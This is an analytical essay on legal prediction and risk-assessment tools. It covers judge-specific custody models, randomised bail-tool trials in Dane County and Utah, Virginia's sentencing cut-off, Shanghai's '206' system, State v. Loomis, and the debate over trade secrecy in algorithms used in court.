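A legal prediction system may have no single right label to learn. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. He trained some models on the rulings of one judge each and a general model on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to others. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity affects the outcome.

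If he is right, a general model's answer is roughly what an average judge would decide, and it may be one that no actual judge would agree with. But there are other possible explanations. A language model extracted the inputs from the rulings themselves, so a single-judge model may have learned how that judge writes up decisions as well as how she makes them. A judge who nearly always chooses the same parent is also easy to predict. Across the whole dataset, 67% of rulings placed the child with the mother, so a program that always answered "mother" would be right that often. Many rulings also concern siblings from the same case, and a test is fair only if all of a family's rulings are in the training data or all are in the test data.

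Zambrano also left out 966 rulings with rare outcomes that did not fit the labels "mother", "father" or "shared". This makes the statistics cleaner, but a model trained on only those three labels can never suggest a different arrangement, which an unusual family may need.

### What legal experts did in the newer work

Zambrano is a law professor, and his expertise shows in his choice of subject. He wanted an area where judges have a lot of freedom, and French law lists factors for a judge to consider in custody cases without ranking them. Minnesota, by contrast, requires detailed findings on each of twelve factors. Someone without legal training might have picked the most plentiful type of case and learned much less about judges.

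In the other papers, legal experts had narrower roles or none reported. Yang and colleagues studied how legal experts search when they work out a judgment and used the results to train LegalEvolver. Nair and Anish had three practising advocates rate their system's explanations, but not its basic design. Jeong and Lee had police investigators check the reasons for acquittal and rate the AI defence lawyer's arguments. Investigators know criminal law, but a defence lawyer or a judge would have been a more obvious choice. Liao and colleagues do not report involving any lawyers or judges, although they took the idea for VERDICT's memory from legal scholarship.

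The team that reports no lawyers ran the strictest time split, while *Vichara* used the court's own findings even though advocates worked on it. Five papers are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that a lawyer helps a project only with the questions the lawyer gets to answer.

### Whether the model can supply the expertise

Developers may no longer need to know much law, because language models are trained on more statutes and judgments than any lawyer could read. In Posner and Saran's experiment, models made no mistakes on a choice-of-law problem on which human judges did. Liao and colleagues used their 2025 cases to compare DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, with five specialist models that other researchers had published between 2018 and 2022. They gave DeepSeek-V3 access to a library of statutes but did not train it on past cases.

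| System | Right article of law | Right charge | Right range of prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older specialist models | 71–77% | 70–74% | 37–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statutes | 83% | 81% | 35% |
| VERDICT | 91% | 86% | 46% |

The general model beat all five specialist models at predicting the article and the charge, but did worse than all of them at predicting the sentence. The weaker result on sentencing makes sense because a statute usually gives only a range, and a model has to learn from past cases which sentences judges tend to choose within it.

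Yang and colleagues got a worse result from another general model, Qwen-Max, which they tested without a library. It named the right article in 78.8% of their 2018 cases, slightly less often than BERT, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on such cases. They argue that a model cannot reliably memorise the law because there are too many provisions and they change too often. These general models are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones would probably do better.

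The reply is therefore largely right about knowledge of legal rules. A programmer does not have to know the difference between theft and fraud for the model to apply it. But somebody has to choose the system's task, sources and tests, and the model's legal knowledge helps with those choices only if somebody uses it to make them. The group gave the eviction predictor judgments instead of the parties' arguments, so it would have failed as a forecast however much law the model had learned.

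Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan illustrate the choice of task with a tool at the US Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits. The tool checks whether a draft refusal has failed to address a medical problem the claimant raised. Such a refusal would almost certainly be sent back on appeal. Everything the tool needs is in the claim and the draft, so testers can easily see whether it was right. It takes some knowledge of benefits appeals to recognise that this modest task is worth automating, and that predicting the whole decision would be much harder to test.

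The choice of sources also calls for legal judgment. McBride notes that training data have no hierarchy, whereas in law a constitution outranks a statute and a higher court's ruling outranks a lower one's. A developer can partly make up for this by choosing what the model consults. LegalEvolver has separate libraries for statutes, official interpretations, sentencing guidelines and past cases. The experts whom Yang and colleagues studied used statutes and interpretations to decide the charge, then guidelines and past cases to decide the sentence. They also included the decisive facts in each search. Searching for "fraud" is not much use when someone borrows a phone and runs off with it, so the expert asks whether the owner meant to hand the phone over for good, which separates fraud from theft.

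Legal expertise makes the clearest difference in testing. Medvedeva told AIhub that developers often score a model's legal reasoning like a translation, by counting how many words it shares with the original judgment. Nair and Anish used both automatic measures, which mainly compare wording, and ratings from three advocates. Qwen2.5-7B's explanations scored best on most of the automatic measures, but the advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini's. On how well the explanations connected the facts to the outcome, they gave GPT-4o mini 4.96 out of 5 and Qwen2.5-7B 3.29. A developer without lawyers would have had only the automatic scores and might well have chosen Qwen2.5-7B.

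A capable language model could probably give some of this advice too. It might have spotted the leakage if the eviction group had described its six steps and asked what was wrong with them, but the group would have had to think of asking. Some choices in a test also do not depend on knowledge. Suppose a court tries 1,000 defendants, of whom 970 are guilty, using Jeong and Lee's method with the error rates they found for the small model. It would convict five of the 30 innocent people and acquit about 304 of the guilty. A program that always answered "guilty" would convict all 30 innocent people, but its accuracy would be 97% instead of 69%. Compared with that program, the method acquits about twelve guilty people for each innocent person it spares, slightly more than the ten in the old maxim that Jeong and Lee quote. Legal knowledge cannot settle whether that is too many, just as it cannot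 settle where to set the cut-off in a risk score.

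## Whether judges follow what the system tells them

A mistake in a legal prediction system changes a case only if somebody acts on it. In two randomised trials of risk scores, showing judges a bail recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it by about six percentage points. Most decisions would probably have been the same without the recommendation, but the effect was much larger for some groups of defendants.

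### Why agreement is a poor measure

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge's decisions matched the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail tool described earlier, in 75.5% of the cases in which he saw them and 69.9% of the cases in which he did not (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in this trial who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. That is roughly the rate for cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation, so it is not evidence that judges mostly do what the tool suggests.

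A judge and a risk tool often agree because both use the same criminal record. If the judge had matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time whether or not he saw it, seeing it would have had no net effect on agreement, even if he appeared to be following it. The effect on agreement is the difference between the rates with and without the recommendation, which is 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

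This effect barely shows in the overall bail rate because two opposite changes almost cancelled out. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases without the recommendation and about 26% with it. Among people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52%. Among those for whom it recommended release without payment, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

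### The Dane County trial

The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first field trial to randomise whether judges receive a risk score. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. For odd-numbered cases, they gave him no printout. He then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave on a written promise to return. Prosecutors could not choose whether a case got an odd or even number, so the two groups of defendants were alike on average.

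The early analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first twelve months. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but saw hints that the printout made him more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether his decisions became more accurate. They counted two things as errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new offence, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment lets researchers estimate how its rate differs between the groups, because the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both. So if a larger share of one group got a signature bond and behaved well, a smaller share of that group must have got cash bail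 when they would have behaved well on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates, but a trial of this size could have missed a real improvement. In the data that Imai and colleagues published, 211 of the 943 defendants without a printout got a signature bond and then committed a new offence, compared with 202 of the 948 with one. Another 494 without a printout and 503 with one got a signature bond and committed no new offence. On these counts, the printout reduced errors by about 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. If the printout changed 6% of decisions and every change corrected an error, the error rate would fall by six points, which this simple comparison could still miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which can narrow the margin, and they describe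 their estimates as relatively precise.

The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. The shift was larger for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime. Of these defendants, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% got one with it. About one in eight of them therefore missed out on a signature bond because of the printout, and most of those were required to pay up to $500 instead.

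Despite these changes, there was no significant difference in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suggest that this was because the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and because bail itself seemed to change few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under, for example, low cash bail. If that is right, better predictions could not have prevented much crime.

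These results bear on the county's question of whether the tool would help, but they matter less for the question of who controls the decision. If a defendant has to come up with $500 because of a printed score, the score has changed the decision, even if the crime rate stays the same.

### What the trial could not measure

One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases, so the results mainly reflect how one person responded to the tool. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) interviewed him for their interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. He said that as he got to know the tool, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the tool influenced decisions in both groups, and the trial underestimated its effect.

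Hanson also gave more weight to the part of the printout that outside statisticians had built than to the part his own county had decided. Statisticians funded by a foundation, Arnold Ventures, designed the scores, which work the same way everywhere. Each county then adopts its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation. Hanson looked first at the score for missing court and the record behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards for which there may have been too little time to prepare.

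The judge also heard about the printout from the lawyers. He often encouraged them to refer to it, and he asked prosecutors to explain any request that departed from it. If a case was about to end without anyone mentioning the tool, a court employee often brought it up. The same printout might have a smaller effect in a court that only left it in a file.

The type and amount of bail varied less in the cases with a printout. Greiner and colleagues describe this change as strong and the shift towards the recommendations as mild. Writers who worry about many judges relying on one system would expect decisions to become more consistent, although here this happened mostly within one commissioner's own decisions.

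Hanson told the researchers that the tool had improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if it had no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished". The final report found no effect on any of these. Hanson could explain in detail how he used the printout, but a judge cannot see what would have happened in the same case without it. Judges who say that AI does not change their decisions have the same problem.

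The trial also compared the tool with no tool, but not with another version of the tool, so it could not measure how much of the tool's influence came from its developer.

### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, larger trial of the same tool, with very different judges. It covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing, so no lawyer argued for either side. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the tool's printout.

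| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge not shown it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge shown it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| No cash bail required, judge not shown it | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| No cash bail required, judge shown it | 74.4% | 23.6% |

Judges in Utah disagreed with the tool more often than they agreed with it, but it influenced them about as much as it did judges in Dane County. When they disagreed, the tool had usually recommended release without bail and the judge had required cash. Seeing the recommendation still made the judges less strict, raising the share of defendants released without cash bail by more than a quarter. Counting overrides alone would wrongly suggest that these judges ignored the tool.

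Whether this was an improvement depends partly on how harmful cash bail is. Imai and colleagues valued the decisions under many different assumptions, and the more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the printout generally looked. They also point out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change that.

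### What a cut-off did in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing tool lets researchers examine the developer's influence on sentences more closely, because its recommendation changes at a fixed score. The tool recommends an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who score below that cut-off. People one point below the cut-off are very similar to people one point above it, so a sudden difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation.

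Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just below the tool's cut-off for recommending diversion were six percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison after sentencing than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Moving the cut-off by a point would have changed these defendants' chances of being locked up. Whoever set it therefore had some practical influence over their sentences, though much less than the judges, who diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

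Many of the overrides involved young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points. The judges had noticed a conflict between the formula and ordinary sentencing principles and had largely, though not completely, corrected for it. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that a judge's power to override a tool can protect a legal principle its formula leaves out.

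Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not clearly increase across the state as a whole, but they did increase in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence.

Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. This counts against the fear that judges inevitably become more dependent on a tool the longer they have it. The tool reduced neither reoffending nor the overall use of prison for nonviolent offenders. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest they had other aims.

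### Protection from blame

A judge may follow a recommendation without finding it persuasive. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for them than jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. If a tool has classified the person as low risk, the judge can later cite that classification to defend the release.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could recommend longer sentences for people with high scores but not shorter ones for people with low scores. Yet after courts adopted it, sex offenders received shorter sentences overall. Stevenson and Doleac raise the possibility that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

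Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect in bail decisions. The study compares decisions judges made with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation shifts part of the blame for a mistake from the judge to the tool, so the judge has less to lose by being lenient.

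The usual remedies for automation bias, such as training a judge to question a score or giving her more time to study it, may not help if she already doubts the score but does not want to be the person who ignored it. That reluctance could lead her to detain someone labeled "high risk" whom she would otherwise release.

### Which overrides help

Overrides show that judges keep some practical control over their decisions, but not that they use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a US city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

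The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm did not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. The sample included only 62 judges, so the 10% figure is based on just a few people.

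If the result holds elsewhere, a court cannot assess its human oversight by counting overrides. A rule that encouraged all 62 judges to depart from the algorithm more often might well make their decisions less accurate. The court would do better to find out which judges' overrides improve accuracy and what those judges consider. But accuracy is not the only test. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants would do badly on a measure that counts only reoffending, though many lawyers would say they were applying the law correctly.

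### Before-and-after studies and laboratory experiments

Most of the remaining evidence from courts is less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If a court jailed 40% of defendants before it had a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean about 30% afterwards. That would be a large effect, but Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

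A researcher who compared Dane County before and after it introduced the tool could easily have credited the tool with the effects of other reforms. In the year before the tool arrived, the county shortened the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. In April 2017, the month it arrived, released defendants could start signing up for text messages reminding them of court dates. The comparison would probably have shown less time in jail and perhaps fewer missed hearings. The randomised trial avoided this mistake because the reforms applied to both groups of defendants.

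Laboratory experiments also avoid this problem, but their participants were not judges and their answers did not affect anyone's liberty. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone. People who received the advice wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both black and white defendants, although the advice's effects differed by race for high-risk defendants.

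Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view that the effects are modest is sound for risk scores in American courts. They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, but this is less certain. The average effect can be modest even if a few judges follow the score every time, and Albright found a considerably larger effect in borderline cases, where a recommendation can most easily change the decision.

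### Shanghai's "206" system

Evidence from China suggests that an AI system can also affect a sentence through the prosecutor. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) studies the "206" system, which assists prosecutors and judges in Shanghai at every stage of criminal cases. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system finds similar past cases and recommends a sentence, using more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it.

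The gap of ten percentage points does not show that judges deferred to the system. Judges accepted or rejected the prosecutor's proposal, and nobody assigned cases to the system at random. Prosecutors may have used it more in routine cases, where judges would have accepted most proposals anyway. The system also learned from past verdicts, so it may have helped prosecutors predict what the judge would decide. In that case, the judges influenced the recommendations, and the higher acceptance rate would reflect accurate prediction.

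Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives more reason for concern. They report that prosecutors who saw the system's number first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts of the case called for a different sentence. They also found that the system made it easier to avoid responsibility, because people could blame a wrong sentence on the algorithm, its developer, or the prosecutor or judge who had relied on it. These findings come from interviews and practice, so they cannot show how many sentences changed.

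Prosecutors may also show the system's prediction to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. Wu and Lin say 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through the procedure that offers leniency in return for a plea. A defendant who sees a forecast of three to five years may accept an offer he would otherwise have refused. The judge then receives an agreed proposal and may never learn that it originated in the system's prediction.

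The same could happen elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study which found that American judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a prosecutor in such a court based that recommendation on a number from a risk tool, the tool would strongly influence a judge who never used it.

### Whether the findings carry over to drafted rulings

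All of the trials described here tested scores and short recommendations. A draft ruling probably has more influence. Hanson could ignore his printout without extra work, but a judge who rejects a ten-page draft has to write another or ask for one, which may take her an afternoon. A draft also gives her reasons, wording and a choice of issues. She may change the result but keep the draft's account of the facts, and a researcher who looked only at who won would record a complete override.

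On the other hand, a judge who reads a draft closely can find a weak step in its reasoning, whereas a score of 5 out of 6 gives her no reasoning to check.

Researchers could test how drafts influence judges without deciding which ruling is legally correct. In a hypothetical experiment, 300 judges read the same eviction file. Of the 100 who get no draft, 50 rule for the tenant. Of the 100 who get a draft favouring the tenant, 62 rule for the tenant, compared with 41 of the 100 who get a draft favouring the landlord. The choice of draft therefore changes the outcome for 21 tenants in every hundred. The agreement rate alone could make the judges seem more independent than they are, because they agree with their drafts only about 60% of the time and half would have agreed without one.

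This experiment would compare two versions of the tool with each other as well as with no tool. The 21 points therefore measure the influence of whoever determines which way the draft leans, which the Dane County trial could not measure. With real products, researchers could give judges drafts from two vendors, or from one vendor before and after an update.

### Deciding before seeing the output

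Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. Several judges described earlier say they already work this way, and Hochman's objection to AI-written tentative rulings assumes that the order matters. Several experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list support this assumption, since the professional judges in them showed anchoring. The Dane County trial did not test Wu and Lin's proposal, because Hanson usually read the printout while reviewing the charges and the police statement.

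A court could require the judge to enter a provisional decision and a sentence or two of reasons before the software displays its score. She could then change her mind, and the software would record both decisions. This would protect the first decision from anchoring, and it would let researchers compare her two decisions in the same case instead of comparing groups of cases. If she changed 3% of her decisions after seeing the score, nearly all of them towards detention, the court would know the size and direction of the influence.

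The record would be less reliable if judges stopped taking the first decision seriously. A first appearance in Dane County lasted three to seven minutes, and a commissioner might hear 40 in an afternoon. With so little time, a judge who knows the score is coming may type "release" as a formality and make her actual decision after seeing it.

Having judges decide before they see the prediction also does little to reduce their fear of blame. A judge who writes "release" and then sees "high risk" still has reason to protect herself. Her fear may even be stronger, because the file now shows that she saw the warning and had to choose whether to act on it. A deviation alert could create the same pressure.

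Forming an opinion before seeing the system's output also does not protect a judge from earlier influence. In Shanghai, a judge could form an opinion before opening the "206" system and still start from a prosecutor's proposal that the system had shaped. A tool may also influence experienced users when they don't see its output. Hanson thought he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout, so after a few years his independent first opinion might already have included the tool's way of weighing a criminal record.

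Having judges decide before they see the score may also make some decisions less accurate. People tend to defend an answer they have committed to, so a judge who has already written down her reasons may dismiss good advice. If most judges' overrides are as poor as Angelova and colleagues found, a procedure that leads to more overrides would also lead to more wrong predictions. A court that mainly wants accurate forecasts might therefore show the score first and accept some anchoring. A court that wants the judge's own assessment should have her decide first, and should check the record of changed decisions to see whether the rule is working.

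## Whether judges and parties can examine the system

A judge who records her decision before and after seeing a score can tell whether the score changed her mind, but not whether it should have. She or the parties would have to examine the tool to determine that, and they often get very little information about it. A defendant may see his score but not the formula behind it, and a litigant may never learn that the judge used a drafting assistant.

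### Six forms of access

Suppose a state's law forbids judges to hold an arrest against a defendant if it ended in acquittal. A developer who does not know this builds a bail tool that counts every arrest. The tool gives a risk score of 7 out of 10 to a man with four arrests, one of which ended in acquittal. Whether his lawyer can discover the mistake depends on what she is allowed to see.

| What the lawyer gets | What it reveals | Does it expose the mistake? |
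|---|---|---|
| Notice that the court used a tool | There is something to ask about | No |
| The inputs and output in this case | "Prior arrests: 4" and a score of 7 | Probably, if she knows about the acquittal |
| Validation studies | How often people with each score missed court | Probably not |
| Training data | Which records and which label the developer used | Perhaps, if the records show acquittals |
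| Source code | The line that adds up the arrests | Yes, if the reader also knows the statute |
| The ability to rerun the tool | A score of 5 with three arrests instead of four | Yes, along with its effect on this man |

A validation study compares a tool's predictions with what people later did. This tool could perform well in such a study, because counting the forbidden arrests might make its predictions more accurate. So a court that asks only for validation studies can end up with an accurate tool that violates the law.

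Rerunning the tool reveals more about a single case than anything else on the list, and it doesn't require the developer to disclose the formula. Prisoners in New York once did a rough version of this themselves, as Rebecca Wexler, then a criminal defense lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, reported in Washington Monthly. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016, partly because COMPAS rated him a high risk for prison misconduct. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but the official who filled in the questionnaire had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

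Rodríguez could not tell from his own report whether that answer mattered, so he compared it with other prisoners' reports. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1. An official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change too, but nobody redid his assessment, and he went back before the board in January 2017 with the same score.

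His method worked because he already suspected question 19. A lawyer who has never heard of the rule on acquittals would not think to remove an arrest and run the tool again.

### Why source code reveals little about a language model

In a points formula, the code contains the rule, so a lawyer can compare it with the statute. A language model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. What the model writes depends on those numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training, so two models with nearly identical code can give opposite answers. A model can have many billions of weights. No single weight represents the rule on acquittals, so even the developer could not point to one that does. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) adds that the unpredictability of language models makes it harder to explain their processing and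 to notice when something has gone wrong.

A lawyer would learn more from the standing instructions, the contents of the source library and a log of the judge's questions and the system's answers. Rerunning a language model also works but takes more effort. The model may answer the same question differently on different days, so the lawyer might need 20 runs with each version of the facts. The vendor must also have kept the version the judge used, since its replacement would be a different tool.

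### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on these questions is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the shooting charges.

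The state's corrections department attached a COMPAS assessment to its pre-sentence report. Three scores, each on a scale of one to ten, showed that Loomis had a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The department warned in the report that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, which he said "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed a total of 11 years, six of them in confinement.

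Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the weights and the calculation as trade secrets. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the score violated his right to due process in three ways.

Loomis first argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check its accuracy without the formula. His lawyers relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have challenged any errors. In the terms used above, he had notice, inputs and output, which the court considered enough.

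He also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while the law entitled him to a sentence based on his own character and conduct. The justices partly agreed. According to the corrections department's guidance, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A sentence based on the score alone would therefore raise a due process problem, but the justices thought a judge could weigh the score alongside other facts.

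Loomis's third argument was about sex, because he believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said it only compared men's results with those of other men. Because of the secrecy, neither side could prove its account, and the court upheld the practice without deciding which was true. It reasoned that accounting for sex makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

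All the justices agreed that judges may consider COMPAS, but they set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. And every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

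- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
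- the company developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost. The trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given COMPAS "little or no weight".

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson raised a more basic problem, the court's "lack of understanding" of the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

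### What a warning can correct

To correct a score, a judge needs to know which way it is wrong and by how much. Suppose that, nationally, 60% of people who score 8 reoffend. If a local study found a figure of 45% in Wisconsin, a judge could allow for the difference. If she has only a warning that nobody has done the study, she knows that 60% may be wrong, but the true figure could as easily be 70% as 45%. She therefore doesn't know whether to be more lenient or more severe.

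The warning about minority offenders has the same weakness. The court cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge sentencing a black defendant who scores 8 cannot tell whether he was wrongly rated, and if she lowered every black defendant's score by a point to be safe, she would be sentencing by race.

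The warnings are also identical in every case. A judge reading Rodríguez's report would have seen the same five warnings as a judge whose defendant's questionnaire was accurate, and nothing in them would have led her to check question 19.

They can still persuade a judge to give the score less weight or ignore it, which helps when the tool is poor. But this is less precise than correcting the tool's errors, because the judge then discounts accurate scores too. The experiments on anchoring also suggest that a judge who decides to disregard a number may not fully succeed.

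The duty to give independent reasons looks stronger, but a judge can meet it by showing that the sentence could be justified without the score, even if she would not have chosen that sentence without it. The judge in the invented bail hearing, who switched to detention after reading "high risk", could have met the same duty by citing the man's missed court date, which was already in the file when she leaned towards release. An appeal court would find her reasons sufficient, even though the score changed her decision. The Loomis judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but he had no better way of knowing than the Dane County commissioner who was sure the bail tool had improved his decisions.

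### After Loomis

Written Description (2017) recounts that the US Supreme Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, for an opinion on Loomis's case and then declined to hear it. The Wisconsin ruling therefore stands, though it does not bind other states.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas trial judge used the Level of Service Inventory to set probation conditions but let the defendant see only a summary of his results. An appeals court held that this violated due process because he could not challenge answers he had not read. The ruling is consistent with *Loomis*, where the defendant had been given his answers, but neither defendant was given the weights used to calculate his score.

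### Wexler's argument against trade secrecy

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's know-how, and a defendant is not a competitor. When a judge treats the information as privileged, the defendant often has to show that it could be necessary to his case before anyone on his side has seen it. Wexler would have the company disclose it under a protective order, which lets the defence use the material in the case and punishes anyone who leaks it. Judges routinely issue such orders in civil lawsuits. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress listed on her CV (Wexler, 2025), would have written the proposal into law.

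The vendors reply that disclosure could put them out of business. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA-matching program TrueAllele, told courts that anyone who saw its source code could copy the technology his company needs to stay solvent. A Pennsylvania judge accepted this argument in 2016 and refused to let Michael Robinson, who faced the death penalty, examine the code. She also worried that Perlin might decline to testify for the prosecution if she ordered disclosure. A jury later acquitted Robinson. Vendors and their supporters also argue that without secrecy, companies would invest less in such tools or stop selling them to governments.

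Wexler's counterexample is TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix, which offered defendants its source code under a protective order and claimed 54% of the US market. Its developer, John Buckleton, said that the business depended on training and support. Natalie Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* likewise argues that developers don't need secrecy to produce well-designed tools. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave another defendant access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which is close to what Wexler had proposed.

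Her opponents are right that a protective order can fail. She acknowledges that experts in a small industry may work for a competitor, and that Coca-Cola once conceded disputed facts in a lawsuit rather than reveal its formula under such an order. The maker of a risk score may also have more to lose than the maker of STRmix, because a rival could quickly copy a short list of weights. The Public Safety Assessment's weights are public, but a foundation paid for it, so its costs didn't have to be recovered through sales.

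However, the secret in a risk score may not be worth much. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Even if disclosure caused a large commercial loss, that would be a poor reason to keep a man from checking the evidence for his own imprisonment. Wexler's argument is stronger, at least where a protective order is available.

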